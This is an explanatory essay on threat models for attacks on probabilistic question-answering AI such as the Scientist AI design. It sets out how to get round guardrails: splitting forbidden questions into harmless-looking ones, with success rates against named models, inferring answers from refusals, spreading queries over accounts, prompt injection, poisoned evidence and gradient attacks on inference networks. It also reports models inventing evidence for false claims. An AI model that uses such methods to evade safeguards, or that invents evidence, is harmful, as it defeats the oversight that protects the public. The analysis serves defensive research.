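# Crafted questions and poisoned evidence: threat models for outside attacks on a question-answering AI

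## How the system answers, and what an outsider can reach

A probabilistic question-answering AI takes a statement and some background evidence and returns the probability that the statement is true. A doctor might ask how likely a diagnosis is given some test results, or an engineer might ask how likely a planned action is to injure someone. People who neither build nor run such a system can still cause harm with it. They can ask questions whose true answers are dangerous, tamper with the evidence so that the answers are wrong, or probe the system until they find inputs that it handles badly.

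One prominent design of this kind is Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in Montreal in June 2025. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says the sole purpose of its central component, the Predictor, is to model the world accurately and neutrally. Researchers were still building the system when Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* appeared in November 2026, so there is no finished Scientist AI to attack. The measurements come mostly from deployed language models and from the smaller statistical networks that scientists already use.

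### A posterior and its approximation

Suppose it rains on one day in five. Rain leaves the lawn wet nine times in ten, and on one dry day in ten a sprinkler wets it anyway. Someone looks out and sees wet grass. Of 100 days, 20 are rainy and 18 of those have a wet lawn; 80 are dry and 8 of those have a wet lawn. So 18 of the 26 wet-lawn days had rain:

P(rain | wet) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

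The one-in-five figure is the prior, the wet grass is the evidence, and 69% is the posterior, the probability that follows from the two by Bayes' rule. The rule includes no test of whether the evidence is genuine, so the calculation still gives 69% if a neighbour hosed the lawn as a prank.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to whole theories of how the world works. A theory's weight is proportional to its prior times the likelihood of the data under that theory, and the prior shrinks exponentially with the number of bits needed to write the theory down. The ideal system answers a question by averaging the predictions of all theories by weight. If two theories share the weight equally, and one gives a 90% chance of harm and the other 10%, the answer is 50%. A system that picked either one would be overconfident.

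Nobody can compute this average exactly for any but small questions. A question about wet grass leaves many facts unstated (snow, sleet, sprinklers), and the exact answer requires summing over every combination of them. Fifty yes-or-no facts have about 10^15 combinations. Developers therefore train an inference network, a neural network that outputs an approximate posterior in one pass. Training takes a lot of computation, but it happens once and each later answer then takes little, which is why statisticians call such inference amortized.

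The network's answer can differ from the exact posterior for two reasons. The first is limited computation. Bengio and colleagues explained in the 2025 proposal that training can miss a good theory altogether, or find it and get the details wrong. More computation shrinks these errors but never quite removes them.

The other is unfamiliar input. Scientists who use amortized inference typically simulate data from a model, train a network to recover the parameters behind each simulation, and then feed it real observations. In *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025) explain why this can fail. The simulations concentrate in a region of typical data, and an observation far outside that region forces the network to extrapolate, which can bias its answer. They tested a remedy that trains the network to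 produce similar summaries of real and simulated data. It reduced the errors caused by noise that the model left out, but it could fail when the prior was wrong, because it also discarded evidence that would have corrected the prior.

These errors matter more when somebody is looking for them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that confident mistakes become rarer with more training. They assume that the network converges to the posterior on the queries it is likely to receive, and they concede that after any finite amount of training it may still be overconfident on some unusual queries. Such queries are rare in ordinary traffic, but an attacker who finds them can send only those.

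An attacker therefore has two targets. Changing the evidence can move the exact posterior, and then even a perfect network would give the wrong answer. Or the attacker can leave the exact posterior roughly where it was and exploit the gap between it and the network's answer, and more computation helps only against this second kind of attack.

### From source to answer

The Scientist AI pipeline starts with contextualization, which means recording a text as "source S claimed X" rather than "X is true". Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Flat Earth Society page that says the Earth accelerates constantly upward. The dataset records that the page made this claim in 2025, and the claim remains a hypothesis that the rest of the data makes very improbable. The pipeline records most ordinary text as claims and uses plain factual form for direct measurements, the outputs of completed computations,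 proven statements, and hypotheses whose truth is still open.

In the lawn example, suppose nobody looks outside, and a careless neighbour reports that the grass is wet. The neighbour says so on 95% of days when it is wet and on 30% of days when it is dry. The probability of rain is then about 38%, compared with 69% when someone sees the wet grass directly. How well contextualization protects against deliberate lies depends on what the system can learn about its sources. Bengio and colleagues have specified what contextualization must achieve but have not yet supplied an algorithm for it.

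Developers then train the Predictor on the contextualized dataset. The training objective has a single best solution, the posterior. Training must never reward the Predictor for what happens in the world after somebody releases its answers. Whenever a source claims X, training must include "X is true" among the possible explanations of the claim, so that the Predictor learns to estimate truth as well as to predict what people write.

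A user's query (x, y) asks for the probability of statement y in context x, and the Predictor returns its estimate, Q(y | x). It can do this in a single pass or more slowly, with the help of a second learned component, the Explainer. In the slower mode, the Explainer proposes sets of intermediate statements, the Predictor assigns probabilities to them, and the system averages over several such sets. The Predictor keeps no record of earlier queries, which Bengio had already made central to the design in *Introducing LawZero*.

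The guardrail sits between the Predictor and the user, and withholds an answer when releasing it is predicted to raise the risk of a named harm too much. Human designers name the harm, H. Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, then queries a Predictor twice more, for the probability of H if the system releases the answer and the probability of H if it abstains. The guardrail compares the two probabilities as log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). If the log-odds of H are higher with release than with abstention by at least a threshold α, the system outputs "noprediction" instead of its numerical answer.

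Suppose the probability of H is 1 in 10,000 if the system abstains and 2 in 10,000 if it answers. Answering raises the log-odds by about 0.69, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer. A rise from 10% to 11% adds only about 0.11 to the log-odds and would pass, though the increase in probability is a hundred times larger. The guardrail is therefore stricter on answers that multiply a small risk than on answers that raise a large risk by a small proportion.

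The guardrail relies on the same kind of inference network as the answers do, so an attacker who can make a Predictor underestimate harm has weakened the guardrail too. Bengio and colleagues also make it optional to include past queries in the context for the harm estimate. Without them, the guardrail could miss harm that builds up over many permitted answers.

### Where an outsider can reach in

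The wording of y is the part of the system most open to outsiders. Users can write a statement in natural language, mathematics or code, up to a length limit, so they can ask essentially the same question in many ways. When a statement has both a harmless and a hazardous reading, the design calls for the Predictor to give weight to both, which should make the guardrail more likely to withhold an answer. This protection works only to the extent that the Predictor has learned to recognize the hazardous reading.

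The context x works differently, because the Predictor computes the probability of y assuming x is true. If a user writes in x that a bridge passed its inspection, the Predictor gives the probability of collapse for a bridge that passed. This misleads nobody when the same person writes x and reads the answer, but it can mislead badly when a program fills in x from a stranger's email and somebody else acts on the number.

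The scaffold may also gather evidence while answering a query, by searching the web or a database for relevant material. Bengio and colleagues require every newly imported document to be contextualized before it reaches the Predictor. An outsider can reach the system without an account by publishing a page that the search will find.

The training data are harder for an outsider to reach, but they affect more answers. Developers fix the dataset for each training run, so nothing that happens after deployment affects that run. They may add later observations to a larger dataset for the next run, so an outsider who failed to get a record into one version's training data can try again with the next version.

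Finally, every answer reveals some information. If the system reports probabilities to B binary digits, it can return 2^B − 1 possible numbers, plus the refusal. With B = 10, that is 1,023 probabilities and one "noprediction", so a single response carries at most 10 bits of information. From a refusal, the user learns that the predicted increase in harm reached the threshold. The system can also return the Explainer's intermediate statements to make its reasoning easier to check, but these give an attacker more information than the number alone would.

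### Three attackers

Security engineers use a threat model to specify an attacker's goals, access, knowledge and resources, and what counts as success. If any of these is missing, a claim that a system is safe is hard to interpret. A system that withstands an attacker with a hundred queries may still fail against one who has a million queries or a copy of its neural network.

Threat models usually describe an attacker's knowledge as white-box or black-box. A white-box attacker has access to the system's internals, such as the network's weights, and can calculate which small change to an input will change the output most. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, and has a query budget, which is the number of queries possible before money, time, limits or bans stop the attack. To use fewer queries, an attacker can develop the attack on another model, called the surrogate, and then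 use it on the target. This is called a transfer attack.

| | User who chooses the questions | Adversary who alters the evidence | Attacker who sees only inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Obtain knowledge that the guardrail would withhold | Make the system give a wrong probability that someone relies on | Find inputs that produce a wrong or harmful answer |
| Access | The statement y and the context x | Observations, records or documents, in training or at answering time | y, x, and the answer or refusal that comes back |
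| Knowledge | Some grasp of the subject, enough to combine answers | The sources that the system uses; sometimes its internals | No internals; perhaps a surrogate model |
| Budget | Questions, time and accounts | The number of records, and how far each can change | Queries to the target, and computing power for the surrogate |
| Measure of success | How much closer the user gets to the forbidden answer than without the system | How far the probability of the chosen statement moves | The share of attempts that succeed within the query budget |

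The table separates roles, but one person can play several of them, because the user and the evidence adversary are distinguished by what they can influence and the black-box attacker by what he or she can see. Someone might plant a document, query the system to see whether the probability has changed, then revise the document and try again. A limit on queries would slow that person down, but it wouldn't stop someone who plants a single document and never uses the system.

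### What the safety argument covers

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) addresses a different danger, that training might produce a Predictor with hidden goals of its own. Its safety case explicitly excludes deliberate misuse, isolated good-faith errors, and larger agentic systems that use the Predictor as a component.

The central theorem bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of H too much even behind the guardrail. The bound is the product of two quantities. One is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors, at initialization, among Predictors with about the same training loss. The other is the factor by which training can increase that fraction. Bengio and colleagues argue that the fraction is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, harm requires a chatbot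 guardrail to misjudge 100 critical turns for each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the chance that a Predictor makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence.

Whether or not that estimate is right, it does not apply to outside attacks. It concerns errors that have to form a harmful pattern by accident, because nothing in training searches for one. An attacker searches deliberately, so he or she needs only some errors to exist among the possible queries and can then pick out the useful ones.

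The paper accordingly excludes from its scope adversarial queries, prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that an AI processes as data), and deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor. It also assumes that nobody has curated the data adversarially by selecting records so that the resulting posterior steers events towards a chosen outcome. Bengio and colleagues think such a selection would be difficult to make, particularly once contextualization is in place, and very unlikely to arise by chance, but they do not prove it impossible.

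An "honest" Predictor, in the narrow sense used here, gives calibrated answers that depend on its prior, its data and the kinds of model it can represent, and never on the effects those answers might have. It can truthfully answer a poisoner's question about a poison, unless the guardrail blocks the answer. It can also faithfully report a posterior based on forged records.

Bengio and colleagues expect the design to be somewhat resistant to outside attacks. The system treats an instruction hidden in a web page as something the page's author wrote, which should not lead the Predictor to carry it out. When the system receives a false record, it weighs the possibility that the record is true against other explanations of why somebody produced it. They do not claim the same resistance to attacks that systematically distort the training data or target the contextualization software, and they leave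 testing these defences to future work.

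## Users who draw harmful knowledge from permitted answers

A user can get harmful knowledge from a question-answering system even when every part works as designed. The user asks a series of questions that each look harmless. The Predictor answers them accurately, the guardrail correctly finds that no single answer adds much risk, and the user combines the answers.

People already use language models in this way. In January 2025 an attacker set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel, and one person died. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that the attacker had asked ChatGPT separate factual questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, rather than asking directly how to build a bomb. They also cite people who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used language models for their cover letters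 and interview answers.

### Forcing an output and inferring an answer

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, separate attackers by what they want. A security adversary wants the system to produce a particular forbidden output, and either succeeds or fails. One example is someone who writes a jailbreak, an input meant to get a model past its safety training. An inferential adversary wants to know the answer to a forbidden question and doesn't care which outputs supply it. This attacker's success is measured by how much more confident he or she becomes in the right answer.

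A model that never produced a forbidden output would defeat every security adversary, but it might do nothing to stop an inferential adversary, who needs only permitted outputs. Privacy researchers ran into the same problem years earlier. Data holders who removed names from their datasets assumed this made people anonymous, but an unusual combination of ordinary attributes could still identify someone.

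Accurate answers help the inferential adversary. Suppose a burglar wants to know whether a certain house will be empty on Saturday, and initially thinks there is a 10% chance. The system refuses that question but answers four others about the neighbourhood. Each answer may supply a clue that turns up 75% of the time if the house will be empty and 25% of the time if it won't, so each clue that turns up triples the odds. If all four turn up, and they are independent given whether the house will be empty, the odds rise from 1:9 to 9:1 and the burglar is 90% sure.

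Suppose the system gets each clue wrong three times in ten. Each reported clue then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the same four reports leave the burglar at 36%.

Calibration also helps the burglar, who has to know how much weight to give each clue. If the system answers conditional queries, the burglar can ask how probable a clue is if the house is empty and how probable it is if somebody is home, then multiply the odds that the house is empty by the ratio of the first answer to the second. A better Predictor is therefore more useful to this attacker, and honesty in the narrow sense of the Scientist AI design gives no protection.

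### Measuring the leak

Glukhov and colleagues measure the attacker's gain with a quantity they call impermissible information leakage. Let p_before be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct forbidden answer before using the system, and p_after the probability afterwards. Then

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The burglar went from 0.1 to 0.9, which gives 0.9 × log 9 ≈ 1.98 nats.

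The logarithm alone would overstate leaks that leave the right answer improbable. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold, so its logarithm is the same, but someone who gives the right answer a probability of 0.009 still can't do much with it. Multiplying by p_after reduces that leak to about 0.02 nats. The measure is also low when the attacker was already close to the answer. Going from 0.9 to certainty leaks only 0.11 nats, which seems right for measuring how much harm the system itself adds.

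Answers count as a leak only if they move the user towards a forbidden conclusion. If they convince the burglar that an empty house is occupied, nothing has leaked by this measure. A system that lied to suspected criminals could therefore score very well. Scientist AI can't do this, because it can only answer honestly or refuse.

Researchers cannot read p_before from a human user, so they use a second AI model as the attacker and read the probabilities it assigns.

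### Experiments on language models

The 2024 experiment by Glukhov and colleagues used multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They kept 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that the safety filter Llama Guard flagged as unsafe, so the filter would catch anyone who asked them directly. The target was Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, with Llama Guard checking its inputs and outputs. A much smaller model acted as the attacker and asked the target about six questions of its own. The researchers compared the probability the attacker gave to the correct option before and after this exchange. They ran the same test with PAIR, a jailbreak method in which the attacking model keeps rewriting its request until the target complies.

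| Attack | Attacking model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology / chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the question | Mistral 7B | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Splitting the question | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| PAIR jailbreak | Mistral 7B | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| PAIR jailbreak | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

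Splitting the question leaked more information than the PAIR jailbreak in all four comparisons and set off fewer flags. One of the four differences, for Mistral on chemistry, could easily be chance (p = 0.32). Flags matter because a service might ban users who trigger its filter. With Llama as the attacker, splitting a biology question raised about one flag per 33 attacks. Glukhov and colleagues suspect that PAIR did worse because it had to get a forbidden question past the filter and also draw out a clear answer, while the split questions gained some information from each exchange.

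These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and the questions are flawed. Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models with strong safety training, answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing, so an attacker has no reason to split those questions up.

Brown and colleagues therefore built a harder test. They narrowed 4,800 candidate questions to 50 on biology. Several strong models agreed on the answer to each, safety-trained models refused to give it, and weak models usually got it wrong. An attacker with only a weak model would score about the same as one who guessed. They then allowed the attacker twelve calls per question to a stronger, guarded model and recorded how often the attacker chose the right option.

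| Target model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Better of two ways of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% |

The GPT-5 row matters most for the future. GPT-5 refused nearly everything when asked directly and resisted jailbreaks better than any of the other models, but when the question was split into smaller ones, it answered 48% of them. As developers get better at stopping security adversaries, I expect more attackers to turn to inference, because it depends much less on any weakness in the model's training.

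The gain from splitting refused questions must come from information the stronger model supplies, rather than from the extra reasoning steps that splitting gives the attacking model. Brown and colleagues tested this with questions that the target would answer, and splitting did worse than asking them directly.

Filters that look at one message at a time were little help. Brown and colleagues measured how often a filter rated a random harmful message as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.50. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on split questions. Further training on examples of the same attacks raised its scores to 0.89 and 0.76. Monitors that read a user's request history can do better.

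The percentages warrant caution. The test had only fifty questions, the "correct" answers were whatever several strong models agreed on, and picking the right option from a list doesn't show that someone could carry out an attack. Newer models have also replaced all seven in the table. But the mechanism doesn't depend on any of these details.

The number of queries an attacker needs also depends on how much each response reveals. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, tested seven language models against attackers who wanted to extract hidden instructions, break through refusals or recover knowledge that developers had tried to delete. Attackers who saw only the answer text needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the model's scores for possible next words needed about a hundred, and those who saw the full written reasoning needed a few dozen. Scientist AI's outputs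 differ from a language model's, so the numbers won't carry over exactly, but returning the Explainer's statements along with the probability should likewise reduce the number of queries an attacker needs.

### When leaks add up

If a provider can limit the leakage of a single answer, it would like to know what this implies for a hundred answers. Glukhov and colleagues prove a bound. Suppose each answer, taken alone, leaks at most ε in expectation. Then the expected leakage from k answers is at most

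kε + Σ I(answer j ; answers 1 to j − 1 | the forbidden answer), summed over j = 2, …, k

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The sum measures how strongly the answers depend on each other once the forbidden answer is fixed. The defence is assumed to be unable to take earlier exchanges into account, since an attacker can start a new conversation for each question.

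The sum is zero if the answers are independent given the forbidden answer, or if the forbidden answer determines them. The total leakage is then at most the per-query leakages added together, so a provider can set a limit for each query by dividing the total leakage budget by the number of queries. The burglar's four clues meet this condition.

Answers that leak nothing separately can reveal a secret when combined. Suppose the last digit of a safe's code is the last digit of the sum of two numbers, each chosen at random. Learning only one of the numbers leaves all ten digits equally likely, so neither answer leaks anything by itself. Learning both reveals the digit, and the leakage is log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats, all of it from the sum term and none from the kε term. A provider who checked each answer separately would find no leak. Glukhov and colleagues argue that dangerous knowledge is often compositional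 in this way, with pieces that are harmless or useful until somebody combines them.

The bound also limits only the average leakage, and a single case can leak far more. Asking about one of the burglar's clues leaks only about 0.043 nats in expectation, because the clue usually fails to turn up and the burglar then becomes less confident. Four such questions leak at most 0.17 nats in expectation. But by the burglar's own initial estimates, there is about a 1 in 28 chance that all four clues turn up, and then the leakage is 1.98 nats. A limit on the average may be good enough for burglary, but for a harm that only has to happen once, a provider would also want a limit on the unlucky cases.

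The secret can also be in the model's context rather than something it learned in training. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes a game in which an adversary infers a yes-or-no fact about private material in an assistant's context from its harmless replies to k ordinary messages. The adversary can first study the shared public model to learn how its replies vary with the secret. Only the model's provider can observe that stage, so the organization holding the secret sees nothing unusual until the k messages arrive. A Scientist AI scaffold that places confidential records in x would face the same problem.

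### Answering only some of the time

To show that a guarantee is possible, Glukhov and colleagues adapt randomised response, a technique that survey researchers invented for embarrassing questions. In a survey, chance helps to determine what each person says, so no single reply reveals much about the person who gave it. In the AI version, the system returns its real answer with probability t and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty reply. The provider sets

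t = ε / (the most that any single query could leak in expectation)

or t = 1 if that ratio is greater than one.

Suppose a provider will tolerate a total leakage of 0.5 nats over ten queries, and the leakages add up. Each query can then leak 0.05 nats. If the worst query would leak 0.5 nats, then t = 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, so the system may answer only one time in ten.

This works because an empty reply comes from a random draw unrelated to the answer, so it reveals nothing. It works only while the provider can count the queries. If each query has a one in ten chance of being answered, a user who repeats the same question ten times has a 65% chance of getting the answer, which is within the budget. After 44 attempts the chance is 99%. A user who spreads requests over accounts that the service cannot link may get those extra attempts.

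The protection also makes the system less useful to honest users. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if an empty reply is worthless to these users, the expected benefit of a query falls to exactly t times what it was, a loss of 90% in this example. An inferential adversary chooses questions that look ordinary, so applying the mechanism only to questions that look hazardous would reduce this loss but miss the adversary's questions.

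A cleverer mechanism might do better than random silence, but Glukhov and colleagues bound how much an honest user can learn from one answer under any defence that keeps the expected leakage per query below ε. The bound is the smallest total, across forbidden questions and attackers, of three quantities: ε, the uncertainty that would remain about the honest user's question if the forbidden answer were revealed, and how much an attacker learns about permitted conclusions from the system's reply.

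A doctor treating a poisoning may need the same fact as the poisoner. The forbidden answer would fully settle the doctor's question, so the first of these quantities is zero, and the doctor can learn very little unless the reply also contains permitted information. A historian of toxicology may want to know something that the poisoner's answer leaves open, and can in principle learn much more. The bound is only an upper limit, and under a badly designed defence both could learn less than it allows.

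I doubt that anyone would deploy a medical system that answers one question in ten. There is also no obvious way to calculate the worst-case leakage, because doing so requires a list of forbidden questions and some idea of what every possible attacker already knows. The result is more useful as a warning about claims of safety. A provider who promises both a strict limit on inference and no loss to honest users must explain how attackers' questions differ from those of honest users.

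### The guardrail and a series of answers

The Scientist AI guardrail acts on predicted harm rather than this leakage measure, so the provider doesn't have to list forbidden questions in advance. The guardrail can act on an innocent-looking answer if the Predictor predicts that it will help someone build a weapon.

The guardrail's threshold α applies to one release at a time. Bengio and colleagues use a separate threshold, A_safe, for the increase in log-odds over the whole deployment, and they accept that many individually acceptable releases could add up to a larger effect. Even when the guardrail uses the exact posterior, their safety argument holds only if the total increase stays below A_safe. The per-query rule doesn't guarantee this, so developers have to check or assume it for each harm and each way of deploying the system.

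Suppose α is 0.1 and a user obtains 50 answers, each of which raises the log-odds of H by 0.09, so every answer passes. Assuming the increases add, the total is 4.5, which multiplies the odds of H by about 90. A harm's probability would rise from 0.01% to about 0.9%. The total would be smaller if the answers overlapped, and it could be larger if they fitted together like the two numbers behind the safe's code.

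If the Predictor received the optional history of earlier queries, it could detect that the second number completes the code, and the guardrail could block it. The history would not stop the probability of harm from rising slowly over many answers, though, because the rule always compares releasing the next answer with withholding it, given everything already released. By the fiftieth answer the probability is much higher than at the start, but it is higher whether the next answer is released or withheld, and the difference between the two can still be 0.09.

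To stop the climb, the system needs a running total or a stricter threshold. If A_safe were 0.5 and the deployment allowed 50 releases, an equal division would permit 0.01 per release, and the guardrail would refuse every answer in the example. A running budget would release five of them, totaling 0.45, and then stop. Bengio and colleagues mention fixed thresholds and running budgets as possibilities, but both require a proof or a measurement of how the individual increases combine. They leave changing thresholds and resets after each episode to future work. Resets would be convenient for honest users, but they would also let a patient attacker start again with a full budget.

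Because A_safe covers the entire deployment, a few reckless users could exhaust a budget shared by everyone, or someone could exhaust it deliberately to deny the service to others. Separate budgets for each user would be fairer, but they would limit the total only if the provider also limited the number of users.

The guardrail's refusals can also leak information, because they depend on the number the system is about to release. Randomised response avoids this by choosing at random when to stay silent. If the burglar asks the guarded system outright whether the house will be empty, it might release an answer of 5% and withhold one of 95%. A burglar who understands the rule will infer from a refusal that the answer is high. The provider could instead withhold the answer whenever any possible answer would cross the threshold, but this would mean refusing many questions whose true answers are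 harmless.

The problem gets worse because the guardrail compares the estimated harm from answering with the estimated harm from abstaining. If the Predictor predicts that a refusal will tip off the burglar, its estimate of the harm from abstaining also rises. The gap between the two estimates shrinks, and the guardrail may release the answer. Bengio and colleagues state that their rule assumes withholding is the conservative option, and that cases where abstaining carries its own risk need separate analysis, which would include a refusal that gives away the answer.

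### False premises in a question

A user can also misuse an accurate answer by hiding the question. The Predictor takes x as given even when x is false, because scientists and planners need answers to hypothetical questions. Suppose a user writes in x that a batch of vaccine is contaminated and asks whether the recipients will fall ill. The system answers 60%. The user then tells the public that an AI gave this as the chance of illness, leaving out the assumed contamination.

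If the real probability of contamination is 1 in 10,000, and recipients of a clean batch have a 0.1% chance of falling ill, the unconditional probability is

0.6 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999 ≈ 0.0011

or about 0.11%. The published figure is more than 500 times too high, although the system made no mistake. An obvious precaution is to print x next to the answer, together with the system's probability for x and its probability for y without x. A dishonest user can crop these out, but other people could then ask the system the same question and see what was missing.

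This precaution depends on how well the system judges premises, and current language models have a mixed record. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, built questions from about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, using five strengths of wording. The mildest asked about the claim, and the strongest demanded an article with evidence for it. In tests from December 2025, models that reason step by step before replying failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims overall, and 37–70% with the strongest wording. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2–11% and made the models take sides more often, so their wrong answers could be more persuasive.

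Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 replies in which two of the models had supported a false claim. About 12% of these replies included invented evidence, nearly always because the user had asked for writing that supported the claim. Such a reply is more useful than a bare probability to someone who wants a falsehood to quote.

Some newer models do better. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a false-premise test. According to the summary in *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* describes a similar change on a benchmark of nonsensical questions. Models from all vendors accepted the nonsense at least half the time until late 2025, when new Claude models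 began to object in more than 70% of cases. The three tests use different questions, so their percentages aren't comparable.

Training a system only to object more would be a mistake. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) compared methods for catching false premises and found that the methods that caught more of them usually rejected more true premises too. They traced the problem to weak fact-checking, because models tended to reject whatever they couldn't confirm. On one set of factual questions, Gemini 3 Flash with web search correctly rejected 94% of false premises but accepted only 76% of true ones.

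Because most premises are true, the rate at which a checker wrongly rejects true ones matters more than it might seem. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 real questions from users and found a false premise in about 13. At that rate, a checker with Gemini's accuracy would catch 12 of the 13 false premises in 100 questions and wrongly reject about 21 of the 87 true ones. When Wang and colleagues weighted their results by this rate, answering the question directly scored better than any of the special methods. The rate comes from a small sample of general conversations, and it could be higher in medicine or law, where people know less about what they are asking.

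A system that reports probabilities can soften this trade-off because it doesn't have to accept or reject a premise outright. It can answer the conditional question and give the premise a probability of, say, 40%. If the premise is true, the honest user has seen a poor estimate but still has the answer.

False premises could also weaken the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues write that the context for the harm estimate typically includes x. If the scaffold treats x as fact, a user can lower the estimate by claiming a harmless purpose or a well-qualified reader. The scaffold should instead contextualize x as the user's claim, so that the Predictor can account for the possibility that the user is lying.

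## Small changes to an observation that mislead the inference network

An attacker can alter the observation instead of adding a false premise to the question. The change can be so small that a person comparing the two versions would see no difference. If the inference network is unstable near that observation, its answer can still change completely.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to mislead a network. Researchers have studied such examples in image classifiers for more than a decade. In *Adversarial robustness of amortized Bayesian inference*, Gloeckler, Deistler and Macke (2023) asked whether inference networks trained on data from a simulator are also vulnerable to them. Here θ stands for the simulator's parameters, such as an infection rate, and x for the observation.

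### The attack as an optimisation problem

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label changes. A posterior is a whole distribution, so Gloeckler and colleagues needed a measure of how far it had moved. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions q and r is

KL(q ‖ r) = the average of log(q(θ) / r(θ)), with θ drawn from q

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A KL of 4 means a typical draw from q is about e^4 ≈ 55 times as probable under q as under r.

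If q(θ | x) is the network's posterior for observation x, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximise KL( q(θ | x) ‖ q(θ | x + δ) ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change (the square root of the sum of its squared components), and ε is the largest size allowed. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker calculates which small step raises the KL fastest, takes it, and scales the total change back whenever it exceeds ε. Gloeckler and colleagues took 200 steps per observation.

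This attack pushes the posterior as far as possible in any direction, whereas a real attacker usually wants to make one particular statement look likely or unlikely. The KL divergence is still useful to a defender because, by Pinsker's inequality, a change in the posterior with KL divergence K changes the probability of any yes-or-no statement about θ by at most √(K/2). Keeping the worst-case KL divergence small therefore limits how far an attack can shift the probability of any such statement.

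### A real change or an error of the network

Some change in the posterior is legitimate, because the evidence has changed. Suppose θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and an instrument gives a reading x equal to θ plus normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The exact posterior then has mean x/2 and variance 1/2, so shifting x from 0 to 0.1 moves the exact mean by 0.05. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance is the squared difference in means divided by twice the variance, so the KL divergence here is 0.0025.

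Now suppose that the network gives the right posterior at x = 0, but its mean rises 20 units for every unit of x nearby. The same shift of 0.1 in x moves the network's mean by 2, and the KL divergence is 4. The shift raises the exact probability that θ is greater than 1 from 8% to 9%, but raises the network's estimate from 8% to 92%.

The user sees only the network's answer, but can test it with posterior predictive samples, which are new data simulated from parameters drawn from the reported posterior. If that posterior is exact, the samples should normally still resemble the observation after a small change to it. In one example from Gloeckler and colleagues, the observation was a neuron's voltage trace with one spike, but after the attack the samples had two spikes and matched neither the original trace nor the altered one.

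This check works better on rich data than on a single number. In the instrument example, predictive samples from the misled network centre on 2 with a standard deviation of about 1.2, so a reading of 0.1 would not look very unusual. The check can also miss a posterior that keeps one good explanation of the data and drops the others, because that explanation still reproduces the observation.

A check can fail even when the network is not at fault. The attacker may have produced an observation that no parameter setting can explain, so even samples from the exact posterior will fit it badly. Gloeckler and colleagues saw signs of this in an epidemic model. The altered curve showed infections rising again after they had almost died out, which the simulator cannot produce.

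To separate changes in the exact posterior from network error, the researchers computed some posteriors with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a slow method that explores parameter settings afresh for each observation. In the epidemic model, the exact posterior changed substantially, and the network's answers often bore little relation to it. In a model of handwritten digits, the exact posterior barely changed while the network's changed drastically, so nearly all of that change was network error.

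### Six simulators and a crab's nervous system

Gloeckler and colleagues chose six tasks, mostly with many measured values per observation, because these give an attacker more to work with.

| Task | Parameters | Observation | Exact posterior under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with normal noise | 10 | 10 numbers | Moves by a small, calculable amount |
| Epidemic over time | 2 | Infections at 50 times | Moves substantially |
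| Predators and prey | 4 | Two populations at 50 times | Barely moves |
| Handwritten digits | 3 | 28 × 28 image | Barely moves |
| Voltage of one neuron | 7 | 200 time points | Not compared |
| Epidemic on a map | 2 | 30 × 30 grid | Not compared |

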